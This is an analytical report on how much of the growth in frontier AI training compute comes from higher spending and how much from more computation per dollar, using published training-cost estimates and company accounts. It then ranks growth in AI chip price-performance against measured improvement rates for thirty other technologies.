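The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so spending's share of the growth is the slope of log cost over time divided by the slope of log compute. In this split, a faster chip counts as higher spending to the extent that it costs more, unlike in the physical split.

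The calculation needs the cost of each run, which developers seldom publish. Outsiders can estimate it, but the result depends on what they include.

### Three ways to cost a training run

A cluster is still useful when a run ends, so its full price overstates what one model cost. The amortized training cost charges a run only for the value the hardware loses while the run is using it, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculate the hardware part as:

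hardware cost = value per chip at the start of training × chip-years used × 0.32

A thousand chips running for six months use 500 chip-years. The value per chip includes its share of the server and network. The depreciation rate of 0.32 comes from an earlier finding that chip performance per dollar improves 1.38× a year (a log slope of 0.32), which lowers the value of existing chips at the same rate. A chip that has been available for a year is therefore worth about 72% of its original price.

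The cost of cloud rental is simpler to calculate. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly rate, which covers hardware, electricity, upkeep and the cloud company's profit. The purchase price of the cluster, or acquisition cost, is the number of chips multiplied by the price of each one with its server and networking, regardless of how long the chips run.

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 new chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking. Each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a similar chip rents for $3 an hour.

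| Cost | 50-day run | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost | $17.7 million | $35.3 million |
| Electricity | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Amortized cost (the sum of these) | $18.9 million | $37.7 million |
| Cloud rental | $36 million | $72 million |
| Purchase price | $400 million | $400 million |

Running twice as long doubles the amortized cost and the rental cost, but the purchase price stays the same. (The formula is an approximation. With exact exponential depreciation, the loss in hardware value is 1.96 times as large for the longer run.)

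Longer runs, which account for about a third of the growth in compute, therefore count as higher spending under amortized or rental cost. Under purchase price, they look like a gain in computation per dollar, even though no chip has improved. Amortized and rental costs suit this split better, because a developer who uses a cluster for an extra month gives up a month of other work on it.

The purchase price of the hardware, unlike the amortized cost of a training run, shows how much money a developer needs before it can start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the amortized cost of the run was $40 million.

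### Costs rose 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023

Cottier and colleagues selected models from Epoch AI's database of notable models that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had a compute estimate. Their main results cover 41 models that ranked among the ten largest at release. To estimate what these models cost, they collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

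A chip's price is only part of the cost of using it. The researchers calculated from the prices of complete Nvidia systems that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips, and they added 23% for the network between servers. By this method, a $15,000 A100 costs about $31,000 in total. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortized cost, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

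Google did not sell its own chips, called TPUs, so they had no purchase price. The researchers estimated each version's manufacturing cost (under $3,000) and what a comparable Nvidia chip would have sold for (about $10,000 to $12,000). They then took the geometric mean of the two, roughly $5,000 for every version.

| Cost measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
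| Amortized, leaving out TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase price | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 45 models and gave the same 2.4× for amortized cost and 2.6× for rental.

Rental costs were about twice the amortized costs on average but grew at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if the cloud companies' markup stayed roughly constant.

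The growth in purchase price is harder to explain, because amortized cost should grow faster than purchase price if runs are getting longer. Cottier and colleagues calculate that if amortized cost grows 2.4× a year and running time grows 1.2×, purchase price should grow only 2×. They measured 2.5× and attribute the difference to the two analyses covering different models, so the choice of models can evidently change these growth rates by a quarter.

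Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. The researchers consider their amortized costs accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary chips, and a factor of five for TPUs. One of the few models they could check was Meta's OPT-175B. Its training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave an estimate of $1.5 million, and the amortized method gave $700,000. Varying the depreciation rate from 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year changed the average cost by 10–15% but had no significant effect on the growth trend.

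These figures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimated that the whole project used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total cost, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Leaving staff out therefore lowers the estimated cost but probably does not distort its growth much.

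The estimates also leave out the cost of data center buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Part of the other 40% is networking, which Cottier and colleagues do count.

Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found a much lower rate. The cost of 25 large systems released between October 2015 and June 2022 grew about 1.6× a year, with an interval from 1.3× to 2.5×. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero flattened the trend, as they did for compute. The report also estimated cost less directly, dividing each model's compute by the average performance per dollar of chips at its release. As it acknowledges, its cost trend is therefore just the compute trend minus the price-performance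 trend, so it cannot serve as independent evidence of how compute growth divides between spending and computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues used the price of the actual chips, but they often had to infer chip-hours from training compute, so their cost estimates are only partly independent.

### The 2026 figure of 3.5× a year

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a faster rate, with training costs rising 3.5× a year, but no start date, sample, interval or method for that number. Epoch AI's list of training costs still gives the older rate of 2.4× a year, although it includes models up to Grok 4 (July 2025).

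The list provides a check on whether 3.5× is plausible. In 2023 dollars, it gives $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and $500 million for Grok 4, which is growth of 3.0× a year. Growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4 would have led to about $300 million by Grok 4's release, and growth of 3.5× to about $730 million.

Multiplying the growth rates of chips per run, running time and chip price gives a similar estimate of spending growth. The number of chips per run has grown 1.69× a year and running time 1.53×. Epoch AI estimates the growth in chip price by comparing Nvidia's P100 at its 2016 launch with the GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, an increase of 1.21× a year over nine years. The product of the three rates is 3.1× a year, or 2.9× with the slower growth in running time found for language models since 2020.

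Both checks are rough, but they suggest that costs have recently grown faster than 2.4× and perhaps not quite as fast as 3.5×. Also, if Epoch AI obtained 3.5× by dividing 5× growth in compute by a price-performance trend, as it did in 2023, then dividing 5× by 3.5× would only recover that trend.

### How much computing speed a dollar buys

Price-performance can also be measured directly from chip sales. Epoch AI used sales and price data for 24 types of AI chip. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined peak speed of all the chips sold, adjusted for number format, by the total spent on them.

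By this measure, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

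| | Share of spending, Q2 2024 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 | Performance per dollar, Q4 2025 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 70% | 1% | 1.00 |
| GB200 | – | 26% | 1.76 |
| GB300 | – | 53% | 2.33 |
| Google TPU v6e | – | 3% | 5.88 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.5% | 2% | 4.38 |
| Others | 29% | 15% | Varies |

The performance per dollar of any one chip changes little in these data. The H100's rose by a quarter over the three years, because Epoch AI models its price as falling from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the dollar's value. Nearly all the rest of the gain came from buyers moving to newer chips.

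A growth rate fitted to such a series depends on where the series starts and stops. Ending in mid-2024 would give 6% a year. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, which is 40% a year rather than 49%. A longer comparison supports the 49% figure, although it involves only two chips. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at launch, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

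The spurts also make spending's share vary a lot from year to year. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year throughout. Spending contributes 96% of the growth when price-performance improves by 6% a year, but 57% when price-performance doubles each year. Better price-performance contributes the rest. These shares apply to a developer buying new chips at the time. Training runs reflect changes in price-performance later, because developers have to install the chips first and then keep using them for years.

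Epoch AI's prices cover the chip alone, without the server, and its speeds are the peaks listed on datasheets. Google's and Amazon's chips score high partly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. An outside customer renting one of Google's TPUs would get a much smaller advantage.

### Why the estimates of spending's share differ

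Dividing growth in compute by growth in cost gives growth in computation per dollar. Epoch AI's older and newer figures give different results.

| | Older figures | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× a year (since 2018) | 5× a year (since 2020) |
| Training cost | 2.4× a year (2016–2023) | 3.5× a year (period unpublished) |
| Computation per dollar | 1.75× a year | 1.43× a year |
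| Spending's share of log growth | 61% | 78% |

The difference may be partly chance. The 90% intervals are 3.6–4.9× for the older compute trend and 2.0–2.9× for the older cost trend. If the two errors are independent, computation per dollar grew somewhere between 1.4× and 2.2× a year, a range that includes the newer figure of 1.43×. (They are probably not fully independent, since many of the same models appear in both trends, and the true range may be narrower.)

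Each column of the table divides a trend for one group of models by a trend for a different group. Epoch AI's cost list avoids this mismatch because it gives compute and cost for the same 59 models. The results below come from straight-line fits to the logarithms of compute and cost. The rows marked "trimmed" leave out the five models whose compute per dollar is furthest from the overall trend: AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used very little compute for their cost, and LUKE, ViT-G/14 and FLAN, which used a lot.

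| Models released | Number | Compute | Cost | Computation per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2023 | 51 | 4.5× | 2.4× | 1.83× | 60% |
| 2016–2023, trimmed | 46 | 4.3× | 2.8× | 1.55× | 70% |
| 2016–2025 | 59 | 4.5× | 2.7× | 1.65× | 67% |
| 2016–2025, trimmed | 54 | 4.5× | 3.0× | 1.48× | 74% |
| 2020–2025 | 38 | 5.1× | 4.6× | 1.11× | 94% |
| 2020–2025, trimmed | 35 | 5.0× | 4.0× | 1.25× | 86% |

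The top row reproduces the published 2.4× and almost the same share for spending, so mismatched samples do not explain the older estimate. But that estimate depends heavily on the two AlphaGo systems, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2017. Removing them raises spending's share from 60% to 70%.

The period matters more, because since 2020 costs have grown much faster than over the full span and computation per dollar has grown more slowly. A start date of 2020 would therefore explain why the dashboard's cost figure of 3.5× is so much higher than 2.4×, though the list gives 4.0× or more for that period. The post-2020 results are the least reliable in the table because the list rounds costs to one significant figure and includes only one model from after August 2024, Grok 4.

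Before 2020, many developers were still moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numerical precision in training, which gave them more operations per dollar of hardware. Standard price-performance series leave out this gain. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, and the figure of 1.38× a year that Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation is also based on 32-bit speeds.

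In an analysis of the power that training requires, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement over ten years to lower precision, or 1.23× a year if spread evenly. Multiplying that by the 32-bit rate of 1.38× gives 1.70× a year, close to the older estimate of 1.75×. The 32-bit rate alone is close to the newer estimate of 1.43×. Growth in computation per dollar also slowed in the cost list, from 1.67× a year among models from before 2020, excluding AlphaGo, to 1.25× a year afterwards in the trimmed data.

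Lower precision is therefore a good explanation for much of the gap. The calculation is approximate because the eightfold gain was not spread evenly over time, and the 4.2× compute trend starts in 2018, when most large developers could already train with 16-bit numbers.

**Utilization.** Keeping chips busier also raises computation per dollar. Utilization has grown by an estimated 1.1× a year. Combined with the 32-bit rate of 1.38×, that would give 1.52× a year, which could explain why training compute per dollar has risen somewhat faster than chip price-performance. Utilization explains the difference between 1.75× and 1.43× only if it improved quickly at first and then slowed, and data on 22 models cannot show whether it did.

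The older estimate depends considerably on the price assigned to TPUs, which nobody could buy. Without TPUs, amortized cost grew 3.0× a year instead of 2.4×. Dividing the 4.2× annual growth in computation by 3.0× gives 1.40× a year for computation per dollar, and spending's share becomes 77%. Both are close to the 2026 figures. The calculation is not quite consistent, because the 4.2× still includes models trained on TPUs.

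Google's models have low estimated costs under this method. The cost list gives $30 million for Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP and $40 million for GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25. Google got about three times as much computation per dollar, in part because its estimated cost excludes most of the profit that a chipmaker like Nvidia would add to the price. The cost trend therefore shifts, even if no price has changed, when the largest models come from Google in some years and from Nvidia's customers in others.

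Other developers may not pay purchase prices. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. For list-price rentals, Cottier and colleagues assumed the rate for a three-year commitment, because quotes from cloud companies showed that large customers can negotiate well below the advertised price. If those discounts have changed over time, the cost trends are wrong by an amount nobody outside the companies can calculate.

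The split can also be calculated from directly measured price-performance, without the cost estimates. If training compute grows 5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much, spending must grow about 3.4× a year, which is 75% of the growth. Varying only price-performance across its interval gives a share between 69% and 81%. The calculation assumes that training runs benefit from new chips at the same average rate as chip buyers do, and that utilization and precision stay the same.

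Spending has probably accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute in recent years. Its share was probably lower from 2016 to 2023, at 60–70%, because developers were also getting more operations per dollar from shorter number formats.

### What AI companies spend on compute

Company accounts provide another measure of spending, based on what companies actually paid. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew 90-fold in a little over three years, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

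These rates fall on either side of the 3.5× a year for training runs. The similarity makes rapid growth in training costs more believable, since developers clearly had the money for it. But it does not confirm the 3.5× figure, because a company's compute budget covers much more than its largest training run.

Anthropic's total spending on training models is much larger than the cost of a single large run. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending implies total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, and cites a report that training models cost the company $4.1 billion. At $2 an hour for an H100, a single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 3% of the reported training cost.

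Customer demand can also push up compute spending when training does not change. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). TMTPost's Chinese news item *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure costs at 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Compute and infrastructure spending therefore rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion in three months, far faster than any trend in training runs.

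Some of that increase came from higher prices. The $9.9 billion includes $5 billion for short-term capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals, according to the company's filing, as quoted by Nolan. The filing does not give the difference. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, that $5 billion would buy what $3.3 billion buys under a multi-year deal, and Anthropic would have received 17% less compute for its $9.9 billion than at multi-year prices. Over the three years since 2023, this would lower the growth in the compute it bought by about 6% a year. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper compute from its own dedicated infrastructure, so part of this effect should later reverse.

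## Testing which part qualifies as a technology improvement rate

Higher spending probably accounts for about three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute. Whether the remainder is comparable with progress in other technologies depends on how researchers measured that progress. The main estimates of that progress come from three datasets, based on performance, cost and patents.

### The MIT data on performance

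Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have collected long-run performance figures for 30 technological domains. A domain is a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Batteries and flywheels, for example, both store energy but are separate domains because they rely on different science. The approach builds on *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, in which Koh and Magee grouped technologies by whether they store, transport or transform energy or information.

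*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) uses performance metrics that include the factors that affect the decision to buy, so its metric for solar panels is watts per dollar. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) also allows time as the limited resource in a metric, alongside money, mass and volume.

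*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains one series for each domain, with 398 observations in total. Triulzi and Magee estimated each improvement rate using only products that outperformed everything before them. Where a series was long enough, they used only the years after 1976, to match their patent data. Some series are short, with only five points each for 3D printing and fuel cells.

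### Farmer and Lafond's data on cost

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured progress by falling costs instead. Most of their data come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. Because of this filter, the typical rate of improvement among the 53 is probably faster than for technology in general.

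Farmer and Lafond treat the cost in each year as the previous year's cost plus a steady drift and a random shock. The improvement rate is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost, and this average depends only on the first and last values. Solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The cost fell by a factor of 2,330, which has a natural logarithm of 7.75, so the average rate over the 57 years was 0.14 a year.

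Cost per watt is the inverse of watts per dollar, so if one falls at a given log slope, the other rises at the same slope. This makes the cost data directly comparable with the MIT metrics that have dollars in the denominator. For solar panels, which appear in both datasets, the rates are almost identical (0.10 and 0.095).

Cost is a good measure of progress only if the unit stays the same over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity more or less does, but Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the television sets in their data became much better, so the price of a set understates the progress.

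A computer chip isn't a constant unit either. *Functionality Versus “Typical Product” Measures of Technological Progress* compares two measures of the electricity used to make chips. Electricity per transistor fell exponentially over 12 years, but electricity per typical desktop processor stayed roughly constant because each new processor had many more transistors. Whether chipmaking became more efficient therefore depends on which unit is used.

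### Rates predicted from patents

Few technologies have performance records long enough to measure an improvement rate, and software has almost no such records. Singh and colleagues therefore used US patents to predict rates for 1,757 domains. They defined each domain as the set of patents that share one US patent class and one international class, and left out sets with fewer than 100 patents. The 1,757 domains contain 97% of the patents in their data, while the domains with measured rates contain less than 15%.

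The predictions use centrality, which reflects how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Technologies with very central patents tend to improve faster, perhaps because they draw more on advances elsewhere. Singh and colleagues fitted this relationship to the 30 MIT domains and then applied it to all the others:

predicted rate = e^(6.217 × average centrality − 4.974) × a statistical correction

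Centrality runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the formula gives a rate of about 0.15 a year before the correction. Each 0.1 increase in centrality multiplies the predicted rate by 1.86, so a small difference in how patents cite one another can nearly double it.

Triulzi and Magee list predictions from a closely related formula next to the measured rates. Even for the 30 domains used to fit the formula, nine predictions are more than double or less than half the measured rate. Electronic computing is one of the nine, with a predicted rate of 1.02 and a measured rate of 0.33.

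The highest rate Singh and colleagues predict is 2.29 a year, for a type of network-management software. That is well above even the log slope of total training compute, which is between 1.39 and 1.61. Frontier training compute has therefore grown faster than every measured rate in these datasets, but not every predicted one. The measured rates are the better basis for comparison, because the prediction formula is wrong by a factor of three for computers and may be just as wrong for software.

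### Metrics without a denominator

Although the MIT definition calls for a limited resource, 11 of the 30 published metrics don't divide by money, mass, volume or area.

| Output divided by | Domains |
|---|---|
| Money (9) | Solar panels, wind turbines, fuel cells, incandescent lamps, genome sequencing, MRI scanners, 3D printing, electrical telecommunications, optical telecommunications |
| Mass (5) | Batteries, capacitors, flywheels, combustion engines, electric motors |
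| Volume (3) | Magnetic storage, optical storage, magnetic materials |
| Area (2) | Camera sensors, hybrid corn |
| None of these (11) | Computers, processors, memory chips, LEDs, aircraft, power transmission, wireless, CT scanners, milling machines, photolithography, superconductors |

Seven of the 11 metrics measure the output of a single object or connection. They are computations per second for computers, transistors per die (one piece of silicon) for both processors and memory chips, lumens per lamp for LEDs, passenger-miles per hour for aircraft, watts multiplied by kilometres for power transmission, and kilobits per second for wireless.

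The other four involve precision, time or a property of a material. For CT scanners, the metric divides resolution by scan time, which is a limited resource for a hospital. For superconductors, the metric is based on the critical temperature, below which the material loses its electrical resistance. Joining two pieces of the same superconductor does not change this temperature, so the metric can describe the technology without a denominator. Milling machines and photolithography are less clear cases, because their metrics combine accuracy with the machine's power or throughput, which can rise just because the machine is larger.

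The denominators are probably missing because of what data were available, not because of a different idea of performance. The published series for computers has only computations per second, but Basnet and Magee's 2016 paper uses computations per second per cubic centimetre to explain why computers improve so quickly. Shrinking a chip's features lets signals switch faster and fits more transistors into the same space, so this metric rises with the cube of the reduction in size. Features that are 10% smaller give about 37% more computation per cubic centimetre.

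Not dividing by cost matters more when only record-breaking machines are counted, because the record for computations per second may go to whichever machine had the largest budget. If the measure were computations per second per dollar, the record would go to the machine that offered the best value.

Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, report that a domain's rate is similar whichever resource is in the denominator. Leaving the resource out may change the rate more. For electrical telecommunications, they give a rate of 0.36 a year in kilobits per second, while Triulzi and Magee's rate per dollar is 0.14. But the first series covers 1965 to 2004 and the second 1858 to 1983, so the difference may instead be due to progress accelerating. The period can matter this much even when the metric stays the same, as with wireless,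 which improved in kilobits per second by 0.26 a year from 1946 to 2009 and by 0.50 a year in a series that starts in 1970.

### The test and its results

These definitions suggest a test for each part of the growth in training compute. A technology improvement rate should use a measure of useful output that doesn't change when the user buys a second identical unit, uses the first one for longer, or buys a larger unit that costs proportionately more. Metrics for a single object, such as lumens per lamp, meet the first two conditions but not the last.

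The table illustrates the test with Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. It uses the hourly rents that SemiAnalysis lists, $1.55 for the H100 and $2.07 for the B200, and assumes that both chips run at their peak 16-bit speed.

| Purchase | Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Total FLOP | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 for an hour | 990 | 3.6 × 10^18 | $1.55 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| Two H100s for an hour | 990 | 7.1 × 10^18 | $3.10 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
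| One H100 for two hours | 990 | 7.1 × 10^18 | $3.10 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| One B200 for an hour | 2,250 | 8.1 × 10^18 | $2.07 | 3.9 × 10^18 |

Renting a second H100 increases total FLOP almost as much as switching from one H100 to a B200. But only the switch increases FLOP per dollar, which rises by a factor of 1.7.

The same test gives these results for the components of training compute:

| Measure | Unchanged by a second unit? | Unchanged by longer use? | Unchanged by a larger unit at proportionate cost? | Result |
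|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per run | No | Yes | Yes | Scale-up |
| Running time | Yes | No | Yes | Scale-up |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | Yes | Yes | No | Qualifies in part |
| FLOP per dollar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Qualifies |
| Total training compute | No | No | No | Does not qualify |

**Chips per run.** The number of chips measures deployment, like the number of households that own a refrigerator. Woo and Magee studied deployment and improvement separately for 18 products, from cars to MRI scanners. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve and slows as the market fills up, but they found no significant difference between improvement rates in the early and later stages of adoption. A rise in either deployment or improvement is therefore not evidence of a rise in the other.

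Longer training runs depend partly on engineering progress, since a cluster has to recover from failures without losing much work. Where this progress reduces wasted time, it raises utilization and therefore FLOP per dollar, but the extra days of training count as scale-up.

**Peak FLOP/s per chip** is the same kind of measure as transistors per die or lumens per lamp in the MIT data. How much of its growth counts as improvement depends on how much more money, power and silicon the faster chip requires. The B200's peak FLOP/s is 2.3 times the H100's per chip, 1.7 times per dollar of rent, 1.6 times per watt and 1.1 times per die. The dollar figure is the most useful here because the question is how much more compute a developer could get on a fixed budget.

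**FLOP per dollar** meets all three conditions, provided that the cost is rent or amortized cost and not the purchase price of the cluster. Faster chips can raise it, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that better cooling and power supply can too, by making chips cheaper to run. Like a kilowatt-hour, a FLOP has to remain the same unit over time, so gains from shorter number formats should be counted separately from gains from faster chips at a fixed precision.

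**Total training compute.** This total fails all three conditions, and it also doesn't measure output for people who use the finished model. A company renting chips is paying for arithmetic, but for a model's users arithmetic is an input, and a model that does the same work after less training is no worse. Anthropic's statement that some of its leading 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP shows that training compute and a model's usefulness can diverge.

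*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) tracks how much computation chess and Go programs use and what it costs, separately from how well they play. It measures play by Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. In Go, the cost of each operation fell quickly, but DeepMind used so much more computation for AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, that the total cost of computing reached a new peak.

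The cost of a frontier training run has risen by somewhere between 2.4× and 3.5× a year. If Farmer and Lafond's method used one run as the unit, the technology would appear to be getting worse much faster than nuclear electricity, and they would have dropped it from their sample. The cost of one FLOP, however, has fallen. The two units give opposite results because a frontier run in 2025 uses far more compute than one in 2020.

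### Whether a training run is like one large computer

The MIT series for computers is a serious objection to leaving out total training compute. It records computations per second from 1943 to 2007, with no adjustment for price. If machines with very different budgets can lie on one trend line, the training runs of GPT-3 and Grok 4 arguably can too. A training cluster also behaves much like a single machine. Its chips constantly exchange results as they work on one calculation, and a developer could not produce the same model by running them separately. Pilz and colleagues rank whole AI supercomputers by speed, much as one would rank individual computers.

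Even if a cluster counts as one computer, computations per second measures its speed, while training compute measures the total work done, which also grows when the cluster runs for longer. The comparable figure for AI is therefore growth in the cluster's total speed, excluding growth in running time. Epoch AI's rates for chips per run and speed per chip multiply to 2.4× a year, and Pilz and colleagues found 2.5× for leading AI supercomputers. The log slope is about 0.9, compared with 1.39 to 1.61 for total training compute. The objection could justify a rate of about 2.5× a year, but not 4–5×.

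There is also a case against counting the cluster as one unit. A developer assembles a training run from many copies of the same chip and decides how many to buy, so the size of the run depends on the developer's budget as well as on what engineers know how to build.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a processor is also made of many copies of a transistor, and transistors per die counts them. That count is a reasonable measure of progress because space on a die is limited, so more transistors fit mainly because each one has become smaller. When a chipmaker gets around the limit by joining two pieces of silicon, as Nvidia did with the B200, the count per chip rises much faster than the technology improves. A cluster has no comparable limit. Power supply and networking restrict its size, and building a network for 200,000 chips is an engineering achievement, but a developer can relax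 both limits by spending more.

Early computers and larger aircraft are harder cases because, like larger AI training clusters, they improved partly by costing more. Suppose one aircraft carries 100 passengers at 500 miles an hour and a newer one carries 200 at the same speed for twice the price. The MIT metric doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 passenger-miles per hour, although an airline gets no more capacity per dollar. Counting this as an improvement but not counting a larger cluster would apply the rule inconsistently.

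A larger unit can be a real improvement if its cost rises more slowly than its output. Basnet and Magee's 2016 paper gives the example of blast furnaces. A furnace's capacity depends on its volume and its cost mainly on its surface area, so a larger one produces more per dollar. In practice, doubling the capacity raised the cost by about 60%, so capacity per dollar rose by about 25%. In logarithms, about a third of the increase in capacity was improvement and the rest was higher spending. Clusters offer little gain of this kind, because twice as many chips cost about twice as much, apart from bulk discounts, and need a larger network.

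The consistent solution is to correct every technology for cost, which seems to change little for computers. *What Next?*, a set of research goals for information technology, measures whole computers by the bits they process per dollar and finds that computation became 10 million times cheaper after 1950. Over roughly half a century, that is a log slope of about 0.32 a year, nearly the same as the MIT rate of 0.33 for computations per second. The periods differ, so the close match is partly luck. Memory chips show similar agreement. Transistors per die rose at a log slope of 0.43 a year in the MIT data, and the cost of DRAM, a common type of memory, fell at 0.45 a year in Farmer and Lafond's data.

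Leaving out price roughly quadruples the rate for AI training compute, though it makes little difference to the long-run rate for computers. Training compute has recently grown 5× a year, a log slope of 1.61, while FLOP per dollar has grown by only about 1.4× to 1.5× a year, a log slope of 0.36 to 0.40.

The aircraft rate is harder to correct because the published MIT series contains no prices. The rate may include growth in the size and cost of aircraft, which would overstate their improvement in a comparison with FLOP per dollar.

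## Ranking the hardware gain among measured technologies

Growth in FLOP per dollar is a technology improvement rate, so it can be compared with the 30 rates in the MIT performance data. Since 2023, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 each year. That would rank fifth among the 30, provided the figures are in the same unit.

### Matching the units

The fastest technology on Triulzi and Magee's list is optical telecommunications, with a published rate of 0.651. This rate is a log slope, so performance multiplied by e^0.651, or 1.92, each year. That is an annual increase of 92%, not the 65% often given in papers.

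The rate for processors, 0.363, suggests that the logarithm is natural. The number of transistors per die then doubles every 0.693 / 0.363 = 1.9 years, in line with Moore's law. With a base-10 logarithm, the same rate would mean doubling every ten months.

Estimates for AI hardware usually come as growth factors or percentages, and must be converted to natural logarithms before they can be compared with the published rates. For AI chips, 49% growth becomes ln(1.49), or 0.40. Without the conversion, AI chips would rank third, just ahead of MRI scanners, whose published rate would be misread as 47.5% growth. Peak speed per chip, which grows 41% a year, would rank fifth instead of ninth.

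### AI chips among the 30 technologies

This table lists every technology with a rate above 0.2, along with the two AI measures.

| Rank | Technology | Log slope | Growth per year | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optical telecommunications | 0.651 | 1.92× | 1988–2002 |
| 2 | Wireless | 0.504 | 1.66× | 1970–2009 |
| 3 | MRI scanners | 0.475 | 1.61× | 1980–2006 |
| 4 | Memory chips | 0.432 | 1.54× | 1959–2007 |
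| Would be 5th | AI chips, FLOP per dollar | 0.40 | 1.49× | 2023–2025 |
| 5 | 3D printing | 0.376 | 1.46× | 1991–2006 |
| 6 | CT scanners | 0.367 | 1.44× | 1971–2006 |
| 7 | Processors | 0.363 | 1.44× | 1972–2006 |
| 8 | LEDs | 0.362 | 1.44× | 1972–2009 |
| Would be 9th | AI chips, peak FLOP/s per chip | 0.34 | 1.41× | From 2018 |
| 9 | Computers | 0.330 | 1.39× | 1943–2007 |
| 10 | Magnetic storage | 0.319 | 1.38× | 1970–2003 |
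| 11 | Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 1.34× | 1970–2004 |
| 12 | Optical storage | 0.271 | 1.31× | 1981–2004 |
| 13 | Photolithography | 0.240 | 1.27× | 1962–1986 |

None of the other 17 technologies exceeds 0.16. Camera sensors, power transmission, capacitors, fuel cells, electrical telecommunications and aircraft lie between 0.12 and 0.16. Solar panels, superconductors, wind turbines, flywheels and batteries lie between 0.07 and 0.10. Combustion engines, magnetic materials, incandescent lamps, milling machines and electric motors are slower still, and hybrid corn is last at 0.012.

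The median technology on the list improved at a rate of 0.15, so FLOP per dollar has grown about 2.7 times as fast. That pace is ordinary for digital hardware, though. Memory chips improved slightly faster over several decades, and processors slightly more slowly.

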